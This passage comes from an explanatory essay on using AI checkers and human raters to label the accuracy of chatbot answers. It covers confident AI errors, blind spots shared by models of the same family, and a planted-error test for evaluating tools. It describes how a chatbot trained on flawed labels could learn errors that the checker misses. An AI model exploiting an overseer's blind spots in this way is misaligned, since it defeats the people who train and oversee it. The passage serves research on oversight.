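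The way an answer is presented can also persuade people. In *HoT* (2025), highlighting the facts behind an AI's reasoning reduced the time people took to judge its answers by about a quarter, but it also made them more inclined to believe that an answer was correct. People can't easily tell which aids help them. Kamei's participants ranked the display with explanations as the most useful, although they scored no higher with it than with colored highlights alone.

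### Whether to let the AI label alone

The best argument for removing the person is that Jain and colleagues' AI was more accurate than people on the sentences where it was confident. It was right on about 92% of those, by calculation from the published figures, compared with about 82% for a majority vote among people. People overruling it there would have spoiled more labels than they corrected. AI labels are also much cheaper. GPT-5.5 reviewed a whole paper for about 30 cents in Litvak's test, whereas the earlier cost comparison put one non-expert's six-minute reading of a short answer at $2.

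But the AI can be confident and wrong. Of the roughly 168 wrong labels that remained in Jain and colleagues' best arrangement, about 125 were on sentences where the AI was confident and no person checked. A developer who sends people only the cases the AI is unsure about won't find these mistakes.

#### Errors that the writer and the checker share

If a chatbot wrongly gives 1850 as the date of Appert's publication because that date appeared in its training data, another copy of the same model may accept it for the same reason. *ACT as Human* (2025) notes that models tend to favor their own output and reports better results when a different model does the checking.

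Using several models helps, but they miss some of the same errors. In Litvak's test, the general-purpose models together caught 91 of the 100 errors, 20 more than the best one alone. If each had missed errors independently, together they would have missed fewer than one, not nine. Using several models also produces more comments to read. The nine general-purpose configurations that Litvak lists made more than 3,200 comments on ten papers, although many were probably duplicates.

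Shared errors can make a tool harmful even when it raises the average detection rate. In the earlier case, an answer with an unnoticed error wins 80% of comparisons, so raters who catch 30% of errors prefer the flawed answer 56% of the time. With a tool that raises their detection rate to 66%, this falls to 27%, and training discourages the average error. But if the tool never flags a certain kind of error, and raters become less careful and find only 10% of those errors instead of 30%, the flawed answer wins 72% of the time. Training then rewards that kind of error more strongly than it did without the tool.

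Labels from AI alone would be worse for such errors, because nobody would catch even 10% of them. A chatbot trained on those labels could learn to make mistakes that the labeling model can't detect. Jain and colleagues suggest that a team of people and AI may be harder to exploit this way, since both would have to miss an error. This is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it.

#### Where a person is still useful

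The evidence supports having a good AI checker label most ordinary claims and giving people those it labels with low confidence, along with its evidence but not its verdict. The checker should come from a different model family than the chatbot. People should also label a random sample of the high-confidence cases without seeing the AI's output, to detect whether the checker's confidence has stopped being reliable. For dangerous subjects such as home canning, a specialist should still read every answer, because both the tool and an ordinary rater may miss an omission.

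Before adopting a tool, a developer can run the planted-error test with raters alone, with the tool alone, and with raters using the tool. The test should include correct statements that the tool wrongly flags, to show how often raters accept a bad flag. It should also include errors that the tool misses, to show whether raters stop looking for errors themselves.

The test needs enough errors that the tool misses to measure what raters find by themselves. If the tool flags 70% of 200 planted errors, only 60 remain. If raters find six of the 60, the detection rate for unflagged errors is 10%, with an interval of about 5% to 20%. If they find 18, it is 30%, with an interval of about 20% to 43%. With a smaller test, it would be hard to distinguish a relaxed rater from an alert one. It is more efficient to run the tool first and choose extra errors from the ones it missed. The developer should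 then report the detection rate for those errors separately, because they are not typical of all errors.
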